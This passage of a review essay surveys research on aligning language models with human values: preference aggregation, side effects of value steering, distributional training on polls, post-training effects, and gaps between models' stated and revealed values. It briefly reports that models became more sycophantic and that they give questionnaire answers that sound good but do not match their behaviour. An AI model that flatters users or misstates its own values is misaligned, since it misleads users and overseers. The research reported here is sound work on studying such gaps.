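Developers can address this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under idealised assumptions, the simplest models follow unanimous preferences once the comparisons are spread evenly over all the ways answers can differ. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard one. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du offer several training formulas, each corresponding to a known voting rule, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

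Some of these choices are easy, since hardly anyone would defend a rule that ignores unanimous preferences or lets paraphrases change the result. But people can reasonably disagree about whether to choose a broadly acceptable compromise or the majority's favourite. When there are only two options, all four rules in the table pick the majority's favourite. The Pennsylvania convention that took the vote from Black men faced a choice between two options, and none of these rules would have changed its decision.

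## What training towards a human value target does to a model

After deciding whose answers count and how to combine them, a developer still has to make a model match the result, which training can do to some extent. But changing one value can unintentionally change others, and a model that learns to answer a survey as the public does may still give the same advice as before.

### Side effects of changing one value

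Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, try to measure the disturbance. They had a language model write 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene, the model then wrote two actions for each of 56 narrow values that belong to Schwartz's original ten, one expressing the value and one suppressing it, which makes 29,568 items. In one scene, a stay-at-home father is cooking breakfast. Pouring plenty of maple syrup over the pancakes expresses hedonism, and going without coffee to feed the children first suppresses it.

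A model rates these actions from 1 to 5, once before and once after the researchers try to change one of its values. Let $\delta_s(v)$ be the resulting change in the model's score for value $v$ on sample $s$. Chen and Shen then correlate the changes for every pair of values across the samples:

$$R_{uw} = \rho\big(\delta(u), \delta(w)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation of ranks. The matrix $R$ looks like a value-correlation matrix, but it records which values move together when someone intervenes. The summary measure, which they call the normalised tax, is

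$$\mathrm{nVAT} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{u,w} R_{uw}^2}$$

A higher tax means the ten values are more entangled, whether or not the side effects are welcome. These results come from prompting with eight examples of the desired behaviour. The first number in each cell is how far the target value moved in the intended direction, and the second is the tax.

| Model | More security | Less power | Less hedonism | Less stimulation |
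|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.10 | 0.51, 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09, 0.14 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.06, 0.13 | −0.14, 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.12 | 0.83, 0.13 | 0.38, 0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.09 | 0.56, 0.12 |

The tax hardly varies, even though the gains vary enormously. Chen and Shen conclude that similar gains can come with very different taxes, but given a margin of error of 0.01 to 0.02 on each figure, the tax seems to depend more on the model than on the size of the gain from the prompt.

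The size of these taxes is also unclear. Each value correlates perfectly with itself, so the formula as printed can't give less than 1. Chen and Shen presumably left out these self-correlations. If so, a tax of 0.12 means that the changes in two different values typically have a correlation of only about 0.04, and the paper doesn't report what tax unrelated changes would produce.

The tax can also miss a serious side effect. If an intervention made a model less benevolent by the same amount in every scene, the drop would not correlate with anything and so would add nothing to the tax. Chen and Shen define a separate measure of average side effects that would detect this, but their main results concern the tax.

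They tried further training only on Qwen. Averaged across the saved versions, supervised fine-tuning reduced stimulation by 0.25 and preference optimisation reduced it by 0.08, and both had a tax of 0.11. Preference optimisation moved power by 0.09 in the right direction, while supervised fine-tuning achieved nothing. Both methods moved security in the wrong direction. The eight-example prompt did about as well as training, or better, on all four values.

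The best evidence of side effects is in the examples, though Chen and Shen picked them because the change was large. In one, families are queuing at a free health fair. Before the intervention, the model guides them to the right services and offers to watch their children. After a prompt to suppress power, it avoids directing anyone and waits quietly, so the developer's attempt to make it less dominant also made it less helpful.

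A developer who corrects a profile one value at a time would keep running into this. Suppose the target is one point higher on both achievement and benevolence, but raising either by one point lowers the other by half a point. Raising achievement by one point leaves benevolence 1.5 points short of its target. Raising benevolence by those 1.5 points then leaves achievement only 0.25 points above where it started. The corrections get smaller, but the developer has to push each value up by two points in total to raise it by one. If the side effect were as large as the intended change, no amount of pushing would reach the target. It would be better to adjust all the values together, and essential to measure all of them afterwards.

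Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, found side effects with a different set of values. They trained eight open models on examples of 15 traits, such as honesty, curiosity and empathy. Training in one trait also changed how often models expressed related traits, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training in positive traits made the models safer. But training in any trait, including the negative ones, made their language more human-like, and the models became more validating and sycophantic.

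The choice of training examples may explain some of this. In each pair of answers, only one expressed the trait, and training always rewarded that one. In 55 per cent of the honesty pairs, the original human or AI raters had rejected the rewarded answer. So a model trained for honesty also learned whatever else distinguished the rewarded answers.

Models are harder to match to some people's values than to others'. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tried to match replies to the profiles of 152 Americans, using 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. For a small Llama model, combining training and prompting raised the correlation between a person's ranking of values and the ranking expressed in the reply from 0.13 to 0.52. An AI judge's rating of the replies' logic fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5, although human raters saw a smaller drop. The match was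 worst for people who put power, achievement or wealth first, probably because steering towards those values conflicts with the model's tendency to be cautious and helpful. A developer would have to raise those same values to bring a typical chatbot to the human midpoint.

Readers may hardly notice the difference. With prompting alone, human raters judged the targeted values to be only 0.19 points more prominent on a six-point scale.

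### Training on the spread of answers

In distributional matching, the target is instead the proportion of people who choose each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' collection of Pew questions. On one question, 53.8 per cent of people polled called spending more on education a top priority for the American government, 34.0 per cent called it important, 8.2 per cent called it a lower priority, and 3.9 per cent said the government should not do it.

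Training a model always to give the most popular answer would discard the other 46 per cent. Jo instead minimised

$$L = -\sum_{x}\sum_{a} P(a \mid x)\,\log Q(a \mid x)$$

where $P$ is the share of people who give answer $a$ to question $x$ and $Q$ is the model's probability of giving it. This quantity is smallest when the two are equal. Jo used 70 per cent of the questions for training and kept some of the rest for a final test. The table measures the gap with the Wasserstein distance, as Santurkar and colleagues did.

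| Version of the model | Average distance from the public |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| Original, with one adjustment to its randomness for all questions | 0.17 |
| Original, with the best adjustment for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained, on questions it had seen | 0.12 |
| Trained, on new questions | 0.13 |

The training carried over to new questions almost completely. However, adjusting the original model's randomness, which spreads its answers without changing their order, achieved more than half of the same improvement. Much of what the model lacked was variety, which it could gain without learning anything about Americans. (The adjustment for each question did best of all, but it requires knowing the public's answer beforehand.)

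Training on one topic also helped with others. Jo trained separate versions on eight subjects, including religion, gender and politics, and nearly every version came closer to the public on the other seven. The improvement was greatest between related subjects, such as from politics to trust in institutions. However, *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that models trained on survey answers did somewhat worse on new questions than on new countries. This matters for an assistant because most of what people ask it has never been in a survey.

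After the training, the model got fewer answers right in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo reports from a general knowledge test, perhaps because learning to spread its choices over the letters A to D made it less decisive when only one letter was correct.

A second experiment had the opposite effect on knowledge but damaged other abilities. Jo trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people responded to prompts such as naming something people read besides books. The model matched people's answers somewhat better and improved on the general knowledge test. But it left about a third of its short stories unfinished, and it tended to stop after the first line of a joke, such as asking why the scarecrow won an award.

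The most important result for a developer who wants to change an assistant's values is that training on opinion polls changed which survey options a model chose, but apparently not what it told people. Jo asked the trained model eight open questions, including what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 answers to each. There was no discernible difference between these and the original model's answers. This was an informal comparison on one very small model, and training on written answers might have more effect. But a close match on multiple-choice questions is not enough to show that an assistant's advice reflects the public's values.

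### What ordinary post-training does

Most developers do not train towards survey answers, and their usual methods seem to make models less representative of people. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) found that post-trained models were further from public opinion than their base models were. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether post-trained models are also further from how people behave.

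The researchers compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games. In the bargaining game, for instance, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. For each decision, the researchers measured the probabilities a model gave to "accept" and "reject" and correlated them with the players' choices. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well.

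| Decisions to predict | Base model did better | Post-trained model did better |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of repeated game | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Among repeated games, the base models had a large advantage in bargaining, where correlations typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4, and a much smaller one in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The advantage persisted when both models received the same prompt in the same format.

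In the table, post-trained models did better in first rounds and one-off games, where nobody has yet been cheated or rewarded, so post-training does not simply damage a model's knowledge of people. In one-off games, both their predictions and people's choices were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Once players have a history together, people bluff, return favours and take revenge. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models to expect behaviour that people approve of, so they predict people well only when people behave that way.

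Their explanation fits the results, but others are possible. One-off games are common in textbooks, so models may have learned the standard answers. The models were also asked to predict other people's behavior, and a model can predict revenge without recommending it.

### A fault or the intention?

Shapira and colleagues distinguish a model of human behaviour, which social scientists need for simulations, from a model for human use. A customer who asks an assistant to sort out a disputed bill doesn't want it to take revenge on the company. Developers of assistants therefore intend much of the shift away from human behaviour, and training an assistant to reproduce what people actually do would partly undo their work. Training it towards the values people profess would undo less of that work, since few people say they value revenge.

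It is harder to believe that developers intend all of the loss of variety. The standard form of preference training rewards a model for answers that raters like, and penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as. In theory, the best result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is how often the original model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward for it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

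Suppose the original model gives two answers to a contested question equally often, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer's reward is higher by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time, matching its share of raters. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in popular training software according to Arora and colleagues, it gives that answer 98 per cent of the time. A developer may have good reasons to favour the more popular answer, but here the increase from 60 to 98 per cent comes from a technical setting rather than from any such reason.

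So developers mostly intend the general direction of the shift, but its strength may often be accidental. They could correct the strength and keep the direction, for example by having the assistant present several reasonable views on contested questions while staying honest and even-tempered.

### From stated values to conduct

This would matter less if the values models state had little to do with how they behave. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies to models the distinction economists make between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. Schwartz's questionnaire measures stated preferences.

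The questionnaire seems to be a poor guide to the values models express in their replies. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models two versions of the questionnaire. They also calculated how likely each model was to give each of the five possible replies to each of 104 real requests for advice or discussion. Earlier work with 681 people had established which values, if any, each reply expressed, so the researchers could use these probabilities to rank the ten values for each model.

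| Rankings compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One questionnaire and the other | 0.74 |
| The 40-item questionnaire and likely replies | 0.31 |
| The 21-item questionnaire and likely replies | 0.28 |

In all eight models, power ranked higher in the likely replies than in the longer questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower. The wording of questionnaire items reveals which value they measure, so a model can give an answer that sounds good. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to make the values less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent.

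Persona prompting had the same weakness. When a model was told to answer as a person of a certain age or background, its questionnaire answers changed much as real people's answers differ between such groups, but the replies it was likely to give did not change in the same way. High scores from models playing a cast of characters may therefore be weak evidence of what those characters would say in conversation.

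One limit of this study is that the models chose among replies somebody else had written, so style may have affected the probabilities. But Song and colleagues also compared the models with people, which many studies don't do, and people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) let models write their own advice. In each of 4,941 situations, a model first marked which of Schwartz's ten values an adviser should encourage, discourage or leave alone. It then advised the user, and another model judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between the marks and the judgments, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels.

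Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered agreement in three of the four. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 0.48 to 0.50. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation in its reasoning but then left them out of its advice. Checking the finished advice against the stated values and rewriting it raised GPT-4o's score to 0.58, but correcting only its reasoning hardly helped.

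The low scores probably overstate the gap. If a model says that security should be encouraged and then gives two sentences of sensible advice that don't touch on security, the score counts this as a mismatch. By a second measure in the same study, GPT-4o's advice was on average only a third of a step from its stated position on each value, where "encourage" and "discourage" are two steps apart.

How researchers ask the question also affects how well models' stated preferences match their choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a much better match when models may answer "neutral" while stating preferences, because this removes comparisons on which they have no firm view. If models may also stay neutral when choosing, many do so most of the time, and the match drops to around zero or below. People often fail to act on their values too, but *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase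 Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), an influential study of this problem in models, did not compare models with people.

The first of those two papers also suggests that training can narrow a gap between belief and action. In its experiment, participants estimated which targets were defended and then chose one to attack. The original model almost always attacked the target it thought most likely to be defended. Training on a small sample of human data cut this behaviour by more than half. The experiment tested beliefs rather than values, but it is a reason to train on what people do as well as how they describe themselves.

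Values inferred from a model's ordinary answers may be a better guide to its conduct. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher named Tim ranked more than 3,000 values for each of several models, based on their answers to requests that put two values in conflict. In four models with fairly consistent rankings, the rankings predicted better than chance which value would prevail in longer conversations, especially when the two were ranked far apart. Rewording a borderline request to appeal to a value that the model ranked highly mostly failed to prevent a refusal, perhaps because safety training works more like a fixed rule. The test covered only 20 pairs of values.

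*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested models' preferences by making them carry out the tasks they chose. It found that 20 leading models from ten companies had similar preferences among questions and kinds of work. A developer could use a test like this to check whether training towards a value target had changed a model's choices as well as its answers about itself.

### Does a human-like structure predict conduct?

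The argument that a human-like value structure makes a model predictable needs evidence that models with higher structural similarity scores behave more predictably. The nearest thing to a test is in results from Yehudai and colleagues, who measured the value structure of the characters that seven models played and how well the characters' values matched their behaviour. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.2, and Mixtral, which had the second-best structure, came second from last on behaviour. Seven models are far too few to settle the matter, and most of the "behaviour" consisted of answers to more questionnaires.

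Abootorabi and colleagues found that internal directions closer to the ring had more human-like side effects. This is more encouraging, but the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests after someone had deliberately changed a value.

Song and colleagues found that a model gave similar scores to questionnaire items that measured the same value, but its likely replies to users lacked that consistency. If two replies that both express tradition don't rise and fall together, it is hard to see how a questionnaire could predict whether tradition goes with conformity in the model's advice.

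A direct test of the argument from predictability would compare models with high and low structural similarity scores, all working without a persona. People would see a few of each model's choices in real tasks and predict the rest. If the argument is right, their predictions should be more accurate for the models with high scores.
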